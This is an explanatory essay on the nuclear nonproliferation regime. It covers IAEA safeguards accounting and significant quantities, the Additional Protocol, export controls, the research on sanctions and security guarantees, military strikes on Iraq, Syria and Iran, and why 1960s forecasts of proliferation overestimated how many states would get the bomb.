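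In a power station, where operators can count fuel assemblies, that figure should be zero. In a factory that handles powder, some discrepancy is normal because every measurement is slightly off. The IAEA expects an error of about 0.3 per cent in the material accounts of a uranium fuel factory and about 1 per cent in those of a plutonium reprocessing plant. A discrepancy of 3 kilograms would therefore not be alarming at the uranium factory here. If a reprocessing plant handled 800 kilograms of plutonium between two stocktakings, the expected error would be 8 kilograms, an amount the IAEA says could be enough for a bomb.

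Accounting alone is therefore not enough at the most sensitive plants. Inspectors also put seals on containers, install cameras, weigh and count items themselves, and take samples to analyse in their own laboratories. According to the glossary, absolute assurance is impossible. The aim is to make early detection likely enough to deter governments from diverting material.

### How much missing material matters

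The IAEA measures the danger in "significant quantities", the approximate amounts of material for which it cannot exclude the possibility of someone making a nuclear explosive. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235), or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium below 20 per cent. To compare a uranium stock with these figures, inspectors have to multiply its weight by its enrichment.

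The IAEA estimates in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025. That uranium contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235 (440.9 × 0.60), or about 10.6 significant quantities of 25 kilograms each.

Iran also had 6,024.4 kilograms enriched up to 5 per cent. This stock contains up to 301 kilograms of uranium-235, more than the first, but it comes to only four significant quantities because the IAEA sets the threshold for low-enriched uranium at 75 kilograms of uranium-235. The threshold is higher because a state would have to enrich this uranium further before it could use it in a weapon.

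A significant quantity is a planning unit and does not equal one bomb. It includes an allowance for material lost in processing and, according to the glossary, should not be confused with a critical mass. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, adds that it is not the minimum for a bomb either. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. Moore writes that if the IAEA adopted the American figure, it would have to inspect plutonium about twice as often, and that its budget is already too small. The threshold therefore depends on what member states will pay for as well as on physics.

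The IAEA also sets deadlines, aiming to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month, according to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). It allows longer for low-enriched uranium, since it estimates that even a well-prepared state would need three to twelve months to turn that into weapon parts. With highly enriched uranium the state might need only weeks, so an inspector who arrives on schedule could still be too late. The IAEA has been unable to keep to its schedule in Iran, where inspectors have not been able to check the 60 per cent stock since the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025, as the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reported in November.

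### From a discrepancy to the Security Council

When records do not match, or a government keeps inspectors out, the IAEA's director general reports to its 35-state Board of Governors. The Board can find the state in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement without proving that anyone is building a bomb. When the Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, it cited Iran's many failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several locations. It also found that the IAEA could not verify that no material had been diverted. Refusing to answer questions can thus be a violation in itself, which is sensible because a state with something to hide would otherwise gain by staying silent.

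The Board can then report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The Board reported Iran in 2006, and the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed a series of sanctions when it did not. On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran again, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and both have a veto in the Council, so action is unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

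Inspectors can establish that a state has broken its obligations, yet the state may face no consequences. The five states that the treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons also hold vetoes on the UN Security Council, so any one of them can block enforcement.

### India's test and the suppliers' response

In 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosive, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. India had not violated the treaty, because it had never joined. The test alarmed the exporting countries because it showed that a buyer could use civilian help to make a nuclear explosive. The Zangger Committee had begun work on the trigger list three years earlier, so Robichaud gives the test slightly too much credit in saying that it prompted a response that included the list.

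The Nuclear Suppliers Group began in 1974 as the London Club and has sent its guidelines to the IAEA since 1978. The Zangger Committee drew its members from states that had joined the treaty or planned to, but the Suppliers Group also included France, which had refused to join the treaty, so that French companies would follow similar rules. The IAEA's older agreements covering individual plants or shipments had forbidden use for military purposes, which left room for an argument like India's. From 1975, these agreements explicitly prohibited use for any nuclear explosive device.

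The suppliers left a large gap in the 1970s, when they could not agree to refuse customers who kept some of their plants closed to inspectors. The present rule requires a buyer to accept safeguards on its whole programme, but it exempts contracts signed on or before 3 April 1992. Inspectors still see only specified plants and materials in India, Pakistan and Israel, the three nuclear-armed states that never joined the treaty. In 2008 the group exempted India, whose nuclear test had prompted the group's creation, from the whole-programme rule. This allowed India to buy from the group's members while keeping its weapons.

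### Iraq's hidden programme and the Additional Protocol

Unlike India, Iraq had joined the treaty and had inspectors on its territory. Yet in 1991, after the Gulf War, investigators discovered a covert Iraqi weapons programme that was well advanced. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that specialists later thought Iraq might have been less than a year from its first test. In the same decade, the IAEA discovered that Romania and North Korea had secretly separated plutonium.

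The inspectors in Iraq had mostly checked whether the government's declarations were correct, meaning that the declared material was where the records placed it. They had paid far less attention to whether the declarations were complete, meaning that no other material or plants existed. Inspectors cannot learn about a secret site by checking the records at a declared one.

The IAEA already had the legal right to look beyond what a government declares, since a full safeguards agreement covers all nuclear material in a country. Its Board reaffirmed that right between 1991 and 1993. In 1993 the IAEA started a reform programme, but some of the measures needed powers that states had not yet granted. The Board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997 to provide those powers.

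A state that accepts the Additional Protocol tells the IAEA about much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and certain kinds of waste that ordinary safeguards leave out. Inspectors may also visit places beyond the declared plants. If they examine everything and find no sign of diversion or undeclared work, the IAEA can reach the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. It first reached this conclusion in 1999, for one state. The IAEA used to apply the same routine to every plant of a given type. It has since moved to studying each country as a whole, working out how that country could plausibly get bomb material and checking those routes.

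The Additional Protocol is voluntary. The IAEA (2025) counted 144 states with one in force in mid-2025, out of 191 with some kind of safeguards agreement. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* found that at the end of 2024, 47 states without nuclear weapons had a full safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol. Another four had neither: Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan.

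Most of these countries have little or no nuclear industry, so the raw numbers exaggerate the gap. But states that want secrecy can refuse the Protocol or stop applying it, as Iran did in February 2021. The IAEA did not detect the reactor Syria was building at Al-Kibar before Israel bombed it in 2007, and CSIS cites this as an example of how hard it remains to verify that a country's declarations are complete.

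A smaller loophole was the original "small quantities protocol", which suspended most IAEA procedures for countries with very little nuclear material and exempted them from submitting an initial report of what they had. The IAEA's Board recognised this as a weakness in 2005 and rewrote the text. According to an IAEA summary of its work in 2024, 15 states still had the old version, and the IAEA no longer draws conclusions about them. Saudi Arabia gave up its protocol in 2024.

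### The A.Q. Khan network

Export controls rely on governments to police their own companies. Abdul Qadeer Khan, often called the father of Pakistan's atomic weapons programme, evaded these controls by using middlemen and workshops in several countries to make or buy parts. His network sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan was outside the treaty, so Article III did not restrict its exports. The workshops could fill individual orders without any government approving the sale of a complete plant.

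In October 2003, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya publicly renounced its weapons programme two months later, and the IAEA went in to check that the programme had ended. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. That April the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state, whether or not it has joined the NPT, to outlaw the supply of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to private groups and to maintain export controls. It covers private dealing like Khan's, which the suppliers' voluntary guidelines had reached only in the countries that chose to follow them.

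Robichaud thinks the controls held up surprisingly well against Khan's network. That is a fair assessment of Libya, which spent years buying equipment and never produced a weapon. It seems too generous for Iran, which based its first centrifuges on Khan's designs and later learned to make better ones. Once a country can build its own enrichment plant, suppliers have much less to withhold, and more depends on inspectors.

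### Getting close to a weapon legally

The treaty doesn't limit how far a member may enrich uranium or how much it may stockpile, as long as inspectors can account for it and none of it goes into weapons. Robichaud concludes that a patient, careful cheater is likely to succeed. He thinks Iran might already have the bomb if it had kept to declared, peaceful work for longer before starting on weapons. Iran is the only member without nuclear weapons to have produced uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and the treaty itself did not forbid this. The Security Council had to order Iran separately to stop enriching.

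Suppliers try to close this route by putting special controls on the sale of enrichment and reprocessing technology. States that want to buy it can point to Article IV, which promises the fullest possible exchange. The suppliers have a good safety argument, but several of them run enrichment plants, so the restriction also protects their market. Rules that keep bomb material scarce give existing producers an advantage, whatever their intentions.

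The treaty also permits non-explosive military uses of nuclear material, such as submarine propulsion. A member may withdraw uranium from safeguards for such a use after making an arrangement with the IAEA and promising not to use it for weapons. Inspectors then cannot apply their usual checks while the material remains in the military programme.

A state can also legally build a plant, stockpile material under inspection, and then leave the treaty on three months' notice. Inspectors would know how much material it had when it left, which is far better than discovering a secret stock, but they could not take it away. North Korea, which had already hidden some of its plutonium from inspectors, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006.

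## How guarantees, sanctions, norms and force reduce the wish for a bomb

Inspections and export controls make a bomb harder to build, but a government that wants one badly enough may still succeed, as North Korea's did. Most countries able to build a bomb have held back. Outsiders encourage that restraint by weakening a government's reasons for wanting the bomb, which specialists call the demand side.

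Let V be the security and prestige that a government expects from the bomb. Against V it has to set the cost of building the bomb (C), the penalty for getting caught (S) multiplied by the chance of getting caught (p), and the foreign protection it would lose (G). The government pursues the bomb if

V > C + p × S + G

Suppose V is 10, C is 3, p is one half, S is 8 and G is 4. The right-hand side is 3 + 4 + 4 = 11, which exceeds V, so the government holds back. If its protector abandons it, G falls to zero, the right-hand side falls to 7, and the government goes ahead. The units are arbitrary, and nobody can measure these quantities in a real government, where ministers, generals and scientists disagree about all of them. But the rule helps separate the effects of different tools.

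| Tool | Terms it changes |
|---|---|
| Export controls and inspections | Raise C and p |
| Sanctions | Raise S |
| Security guarantees | Lower V and create G |
| Nuclear-weapon-free zones | Lower V, and raise p if they add inspections |
| The norm against the bomb | Lowers the prestige in V and raises S |
| Military strikes | Raise C and S, but may also raise V |

V also depends on what a country's neighbours do. In 1963 American intelligence analysts thought India probably wouldn't start a weapons programme if China tested a bomb, but after China's test in 1964 they put the chances at better than even. The political scientist Nicholas Miller gives this example in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a discussion of his book *Stopping the Bomb*. India exploded its own device in 1974, and Pakistan later followed. Andrew Coe, one of the reviewers, doubts that such chain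 reactions are very strong, since the United States stopped most other countries even after six had the bomb.

### Why sanctions look weaker than they are

Once a country had started a weapons programme, American sanctions stopped it in only 3 of the 22 cases in Miller's book. The failures included South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea.

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that a selection effect makes this record misleading. Leaders consider the likely sanctions before they start a weapons program. Those whose countries depend heavily on the United States have a lot to lose, so they never start, and no sanctions are imposed. Most of the leaders who do start have already decided that they can withstand the sanctions. Matthew Fuhrmann, another of the reviewers, compares this to speeding laws. Many drivers slow down to avoid a ticket, so nobody should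 judge the laws by the number of tickets alone.

Suppose that 20 governments consider building a bomb and 15 of them depend on the United States. The threat of sanctions deters all 15. The other five go ahead, and sanctions stop one of them. Counting only the sanctions that Washington imposed gives a success rate of 20 per cent, although the policy kept 16 of the 20 governments from building a bomb.

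The threat became believable in the 1970s, when Congress began passing laws committing the United States to punish countries that took certain steps towards a bomb. Miller compiled a new dataset of American sanctions and tested the threat's effect on a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000. He measured dependence on the United States by factors such as trade, aid and the presence of American troops. Dependent countries became less likely to pursue the bomb after the late 1970s, while the sanctions actually imposed mostly failed. In the doctoral thesis on which he based this work, Miller (2014) concludes that deterrence explains most of the decline in new weapons programmes. Nearly a dozen countries started one between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have since, according to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile of him.

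Sanctions can still work after they are imposed if the government misjudged the risk of punishment. South Korea and Taiwan both started their programmes before the new laws, when they had little reason to expect punishment, and both gave them up under American pressure. Taiwan began work after China's 1964 nuclear test. Washington forced it to stop reprocessing in the late 1970s, but some research continued in secret. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected to the United States with evidence of this research, and the Americans made Taiwan shut down the reactor that could have supplied the plutonium.

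Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, points out that Taiwan's leaders may have believed the American threats all along but expected to keep their nuclear work hidden, or feared that Washington would abandon them whatever they did. Miller accepts that he has too little evidence about what the targets of sanctions were thinking, as his data mostly cover what governments did.

Macdonald also notes that the exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group at about the same time as Congress passed its sanctions laws, so it is hard to separate their effects. Miller replies that export controls should have held back all buyers, but the countries that stopped starting programmes were the ones aligned with the United States. This is good evidence that their relationship with the United States mattered in some way. It is weaker evidence for sanctions in particular, because countries that depended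 on American trade and aid often had American protection as well, and may have held back because they felt safe.

The threat also weakens when Washington has a higher priority. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help and gave it military aid while Pakistan worked on its bomb. The historian Jayita Sarkar cites this and other exceptions as evidence that American policy was much more selective than Miller suggests. Miller accepts the exceptions but thinks the policy still changed a great deal, since before 1964 Washington had rarely threatened anyone and had even considered helping France.

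Civilian nuclear power may strengthen the threat of sanctions. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) found that countries with nuclear energy programmes are no more likely than others to seek or acquire the bomb. Such programmes bring a country closer to bomb material, but they also attract monitoring, which raises p, and give the country more to lose from sanctions, which raises S.

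### When restraint goes unrewarded

A penalty deters a government only if the government can avoid it by holding back. Suppose a government expects the same penalty with probability q even if it never pursues the bomb. Only the added risk from pursuing it can then affect its choice, so the term p × S becomes (p − q) × S. In the earlier example, if q is 0.4, this term falls from 4 to 0.8. The right-hand side falls to 7.8, and the government goes ahead.

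Miller thinks that the United States has weakened its own threats in this way, and he describes four cases in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019). Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 war, but the sanctions stayed, and in 2003 the United States invaded because it wrongly believed the programmes were still active. North Korea froze its plutonium programme for eight years under a 1994 deal, while Washington repeatedly delayed the promised benefits. North Korea then secretly started enriching uranium, and the United States abandoned the deal. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi. In 2018 President Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored sanctions, although the evidence showed that Iran was complying.

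These cases differ a good deal. NATO intervened in Libya because of a civil war, and North Korea violated the spirit of its deal. But a leader deciding whether to trust an American promise may care less about these differences than about what happened to the people who accepted one. Miller recommends faster, more meaningful sanctions relief and more agreement in Congress before a president signs a deal.

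Sanctions have still sometimes worked when many countries joined in. In *Understanding Nuclear Restraint*, a dissertation on Iraq, Taiwan, Libya and Iran, Jacob (2023) found that sanctions had at times played a significant part in ending weapons programmes, by limiting resources or changing the government's motives.

### Guarantees, zones and the norm against the bomb

A security guarantee is a promise by a strong state to defend a weaker one. It reduces the weaker state's need for a bomb of its own, and it lets the protector threaten to withdraw its protection. South Korea's experience shows both effects. In 1971 President Nixon withdrew about 20,000 American troops from South Korea. President Park Chung-hee, doubting that the rest would stay, started a secret weapons programme and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials warned that he was putting the alliance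 at risk, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976.

In January 2023, President Yoon Suk Yeol said that South Korea might build its own bomb if the threat from the North grew. That April the United States promised to consult Seoul more closely about nuclear planning, and Yoon reaffirmed his country's commitment to the NPT. The American guarantee seems to have worked again, although Yoon may only have been bargaining for a better one.

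A guarantee can work only if the protector is willing to risk a war for its ally. Bell et al. (2023) attribute the success of American nonproliferation policy largely to American power and to a domestic political consensus that made American commitments believable. If the United States withdrew from its alliances, its former allies would have more reason to want the bomb, and it would have less to take away from them if they tried to build one.

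In nuclear-weapon-free zones, neighbours promise each other not to acquire nuclear weapons or let anyone station them on their territory. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco created the first such zone in a populated region, Latin America and the Caribbean. In a protocol to the treaty, the five recognised nuclear powers promised not to use nuclear weapons against its members. That promise lowers V by reducing the number of threats a bomb might deter.

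Argentina and Brazil stayed outside the full obligations of the regional nuclear-weapon-free zone for more than two decades, while both worked on enrichment in plants closed to international inspectors. In 1991 they created a joint agency whose inspectors check each other's plants. They brought the regional treaty into full force in 1994 and later joined the NPT. The zone probably deserves only part of the credit, since relations had already improved after both countries replaced their military governments with civilian ones in the 1980s. But the treaty and the joint inspections made that improvement harder for a later government to reverse.

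The norm against the bomb reduces the prestige of having one. Scott Sagan's 1996 article *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* contrasts France, which saw its first test in 1960 as proof that it was a great power, with Ukraine, which in the 1990s gave up the nuclear weapons on its soil. By then most countries had joined the NPT, and a Ukrainian bomb would have put Ukraine in the company of outcasts such as North Korea.

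Ukraine also had more practical reasons to disarm, since Russia kept control of the launch codes and Ukraine received American money and Russian reactor fuel in return for the warheads. In the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders but not to fight for them. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. The norm may well have helped persuade Ukraine to disarm, but other governments now have a reason to ask whether Ukraine would have been safer with the bomb.

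### The strikes on Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had built for Iraq near Baghdad. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) to argue that Israel's 1981 strike on the Osirak reactor set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs, and Iraq had not yet committed itself to building one. After the strike, Saddam Hussein put far more people and money into the effort and moved it to uranium enrichment. Iraq still had no bomb when it lost the Gulf War in 1991, which can make the strike look like a success, but inspectors then discovered and dismantled the covert programme.

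In terms of the rule, the strike raised V and drove Iraq to a route where p was lower. It also raised C, since Iraq had lost its reactor and had to learn enrichment almost from scratch. Saddam may eventually have sought a bomb anyway, perhaps by a quicker route, so nobody can say whether the attack hastened or delayed an Iraqi bomb. It did not end the danger, which took a war and years of intrusive inspections to remove. Petrovics (2021) argues more generally that studies of such pressure should consider its inadvertent risks as well as its chances of success.

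Israel's attack on Syria in September 2007 is a better case for force. It destroyed a nearly finished reactor at Al-Kibar that, according to American intelligence, North Korea had helped to build. There is no sign that Syria tried to replace it. Syria had far fewer nuclear scientists than Iraq and needed foreign help, so losing one building set it back much further. Israel did not publicly acknowledge the attack for years, which made it easier for President Bashar al-Assad not to retaliate. In 2014 the jihadist group Islamic State captured the area around the site.

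### Iran, from inspections to war

The 2015 agreement capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67 per cent. When Trump left it, Iran responded by expanding its programme and building up its stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. On 13 June 2025, a day after the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance, Israel attacked, and the United States joined in. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known operating enrichment plants.

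Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a new law at the end of June 2025 because the agency had not condemned the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Inspectors returned to many undamaged sites that autumn, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told its Board (IAEA, 2025). But they could not enter the bombed sites or see the enriched uranium. Earlier Security Council resolutions, including an order to stop enriching, came back into force in September 2025, although Russia and China dispute this.

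In February 2026 Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva. On 28 February the United States and Israel launched a second war against Iran. Two days later Grossi told the Board that the agency could not give assurance that Iran had kept the material at the bombed sites in peaceful use (IAEA 2026).

The United States began to blockade Iran's ports in April. A preliminary agreement in June lifted the blockade for a few weeks, but the deal collapsed and the blockade resumed on 14 July, according to Soha's *Iran cảnh báo ngừng xuất khẩu dầu* (2026). In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, accuses the United States of breaking the agreement and resuming its attacks three weeks after signing it.

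The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September. In Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation that works to prevent war, called the step "an exercise in futility" because of the Russian and Chinese vetoes. Between the referral and the Board's November meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

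Iran argues it can't let inspectors into places that are under attack. Najafi cites two rules of international law that let a state suspend a treaty obligation when unforeseen events make it impossible to perform or radically change the circumstances. He also says the IAEA itself withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons. European governments reply in the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) that a state may not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances and that there is no technical reason to keep the inspectors out.

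Iran's argument that inspections are unsafe is reasonable while bombs are falling, but much less convincing for the whole period. Iranian officials have also weakened it. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the agency could not demand inspections until it condemned the attacks, according to Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*, but a condemnation would not make a bombed tunnel safer to enter. Iran's complaint that inspectors' findings could help its enemies choose targets is stronger, since it remains under threat of attack.

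In November several Iranian politicians called for the country to leave the NPT. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, urged the government to review its defence doctrine and consider withdrawal. On 23 November the chairman of parliament's national security committee said that withdrawal bills were ready and that parliament could pass one quickly if the leadership decided to leave, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Законопроекты уже готовы*. Iran was still a member in early December. On 4 December CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported that President Trump was saying new Israeli strikes would "make sense".

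### Does force uphold the ban or weaken it?

Supporters of the strikes say the attacks enforced a rule that diplomacy had failed to enforce. *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial in New York's The Jewish Press, attributes the attacks to Iran's stockpile and its refusal to account for it, and calls openness the surest protection against another attack. Iran has lost its known enrichment plants and has no known bomb. Other governments can see what may happen to a country that comes close to a bomb, which raises the S in their own calculations.

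Critics think the attacks gave Iran a stronger reason to want the bomb and a better excuse to leave the treaty. The Iranian lawmaker Abolfazl Zohrevand said in TASS's *Iran actually no longer NPT member after strikes on its nuclear facilities* that the strikes and the killing of nuclear scientists had already "pushed" Iran out of the treaty. Leaders elsewhere can see that the United States attacked Iran, Iraq and Libya when they had no bomb but has not attacked North Korea since that country tested one. Admitting UN inspectors did not protect Iraq, where they were working until just before the 2003 invasion.

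Both arguments can be right because force can reduce a state's ability to build a bomb while increasing its wish for one. The strikes clearly raised C for Iran and probably raised V. Iran has already suffered most of the penalty for pursuing a bomb, through bombing, sanctions and blockade, so it has less left to lose. The change in the chance of detection is less obvious. The CIA director said in early December that the United States knows where all of Iran's enriched uranium is, according to Vesti.ru's *США знают, где находится весь уран Ирана, заявил Рэтклифф*, but no inspector can confirm it.

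The IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms of the highly enriched uranium survived in tunnels at Isfahan and at Natanz, according to Radio Farda's *شورای حکام آژانس پرونده هسته‌ای ایران را به شورای امنیت سازمان ملل*. That is almost five of the agency's significant quantities. The strikes would therefore prevent an Iranian bomb only if Iran decided not to use this material, or its enemies kept watching and were ready to attack again. Force can then become an open-ended commitment, whereas a sanction or guarantee that works gives a government less reason to seek a bomb.

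Nobody yet has evidence of how the war has changed nuclear decisions in other countries, such as Saudi Arabia or Turkey. Coe argues that nonproliferation worked during the Cold War because the United States and the Soviet Union would both rather stop every country from getting the bomb than let each other's friends have it. His account suggests another reason for concern, because Russia now opposes much of the enforcement. It says it wants Iran to stay in the treaty, but it voted against reporting Iran to the Security Council.

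### The moral cost of enforcing a ban by war

Even if war prevents a bomb, the people it harms are mostly not those who wanted one. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek article from November 2026, reports that a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Soha, citing Al Jazeera, puts Iran's inflation in October at 89 per cent and the rise in food prices at 112 per cent. The danger has also reached countries with no part in the nuclear dispute. On 17 May a drone damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates, which then needed emergency diesel generators, according to IAEA (2026). Grossi had warned in March that attacks in the region could release radiation and require the evacuation of large areas.

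Some people would accept these harms to prevent a nuclear war. Suppose, for illustration, that a war kills 10,000 people and that an Iranian bomb would add a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear exchange killing two million. The bomb would then cause 20,000 deaths on average, so the war would save lives overall only if it lowered the chance of an Iranian bomb by more than 50 percentage points. Someone who thinks Iran would probably use the bomb would accept the war for a much smaller reduction. But if attacks make a bomb more likely in the end, the war both kills people and raises the expected deaths from a nuclear exchange, whatever figures one chooses.

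Legality and fairness matter too. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and the NPT gives no member the right to bomb another. Of the two states that attacked Iran, one is allowed to keep its nuclear weapons under the NPT, and the other has nuclear weapons but never joined the treaty. An Iranian civilian could reasonably ask why those two countries should enforce a rule that neither has to follow. This unfairness doesn't make an Iranian bomb any less dangerous, but it gives other countries a reason to see the rule as favouring the strong.

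Supporters of war need to compare it with peaceful alternatives as well as with doing nothing. The 2015 agreement limited Iran's enrichment for 15 years and gave inspectors wide access. Critics objected that it offered only a delay, because the limits would expire. The strikes have also achieved only a delay, and without inspectors nobody outside Iran can be sure how long it is.

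## Whether the regime slowed the spread of nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons have spread much more slowly since the late 1960s than they did before. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and Israel all built them between 1945 and 1967, or roughly one country every four years. Only India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have done so in the 59 years since, or roughly one every fifteen years, and South Africa later scrapped its weapons. The NPT is an obvious explanation, because the slowdown began at about the time it opened for signature in 1968. But the pace would probably have dropped somewhat without a treaty, because the countries with the strongest motives and the best laboratories had built theirs first.

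### What the forecasters expected

Many people in the 1960s expected nuclear weapons to spread faster. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, claimed in 1960 that every country able to build atomic weapons had done so. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009), a survey of forecasts since 1945, quotes the remark as a summary of the pessimists' view. Healey was arguably wrong even then, since two British analysts, Leonard Beaton and John Maddox, judged in 1962 that Canada had been able to build a bomb since 1957 but opposed having one of its own.

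In February 1963 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, told President Kennedy in a secret study that eight more countries might have the bomb within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He thought many others might follow, because the cost of a weapon could fall to between a half and a fifth of what it was then. Lavoy (2004) traced Kennedy's public warning the following month to this study in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*.

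Kennedy's warning was conditional, though people often quote it as a prediction that failed. In *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1963) was defending his attempt to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests, and he feared 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975 "unless we are successful". He also left out McNamara's ratings of how much each country wanted the bomb, which McNamara had given him. Only France, China, Israel and Egypt were rated above "moderate".

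American intelligence analysts distinguished between whether a country could build nuclear weapons and whether it would. The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, a secret estimate from June 1963, named eight countries that could build a usable bomb within ten years. Canada could test one within a year or two of deciding to, Israel and Sweden within two or three years, West Germany and India within four or five, and Italy and Japan within five or six. The eighth was China, the only one the analysts believed had started a weapons programme. They thought Israel would probably try unless outsiders deterred it. Since a minimal programme would cost at most $180 million up to the first test, they expected politics to matter more than wealth or skill.

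Forecasts became more pessimistic after China's test in 1964. Beaton, who had expected countries able to build nuclear weapons to keep choosing not to, suggested in 1966 that there might be 32 nuclear states by 1995. After India's explosion in 1974, the CIA listed ten more countries with both the potential and the incentives to build nuclear explosives: Taiwan, South Korea, Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Africa, Iran, Egypt and Spain. Its analysts thought the most realistic policy was merely to "delay and space out successive nuclear debuts".

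| Forecast | What it envisaged | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| McNamara's study, February 1963 | Eight new nuclear states within ten years | Two: China and Israel |
| Kennedy's warning, March 1963 | 10 nuclear states in total by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, without a test ban | Six by 1970 and seven by 1975 |
| Intelligence estimate, June 1963 | Eight countries able to build a bomb within ten years; China already trying and Israel likely to | China and Israel |
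| Beaton's book, 1966 | Up to 32 nuclear states in total by 1995 | Eight at most |
| CIA study, December 1975 | Ten more countries with the potential and incentives | Two: Pakistan and South Africa |

The ten-year forecast in the June 1963 estimate was right, although its analysts expected China to use plutonium in its first test and China used enriched uranium. Forecasters who counted capable countries did much worse. In 1960, for example, the National Planning Association, an American research group, used measures of industry and technology to conclude that 12 countries could each produce two to four plutonium weapons within five years. The 12 may well have been able to, but most did not want to. Yusuf blames much of the early pessimism on this emphasis on technology rather than intent.

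The difference between the 25 nuclear states Kennedy warned of and today's nine is therefore a poor measure of what the regime has achieved, because part of it reflects an error in the forecasts. Miller suggests that the belief in nuclear dominoes was partly a self-defeating prophecy, since it frightened governments into acting to prevent the spread. *The Oracles of Proliferation* (Pelopidas 2011) is more critical, arguing that American experts have kept up a biased reading of nuclear history that narrows the policies officials consider.

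The CIA's 1975 list is a fairer comparison, because the agency had considered incentives as well as ability. Several countries on it, including Taiwan, South Korea and Libya, worked towards a bomb and then gave up. The list did not include North Korea, the only country besides Pakistan and South Africa to get the bomb after 1974.

### How many countries tried

*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored the possibility of a nuclear weapons programme, beginning in the late 1930s. Sixteen of them launched one, and ten acquired weapons they could deliver (today's nine nuclear-armed states and South Africa). Of the 21 countries that never got the bomb, 15 stopped before launching a programme and only six launched one.

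If the regime has worked, it has probably done so mostly by discouraging governments from starting, as Miller's study of sanctions also suggests. Governments that launched a programme succeeded in ten cases out of 16. Leaving out the six countries that had the bomb before the treaty opened for signature reduces this to four out of ten, but that comparison is biased in the regime's favour because it removes the early successes and keeps any early failures.

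Other scholars get different totals, and Bleek notes where they disagree and which alternative judgements are plausible. Governments hide this kind of work, so historians often cannot tell when a programme began or ended. They also have to decide how much research counts as a programme. In 1963 the CIA believed that Sweden had kept to demonstrably peaceful work, but Robichaud, in Asterisk, lists Sweden among the early countries that seriously considered or pursued the bomb. Scholars can date India's nuclear status from its "peaceful" explosion in 1974 or from 1998, when it declared itself a nuclear-armed state. Bleek's list of ten leaves out Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had Soviet warheads on their soil after 1991 and gave them up.

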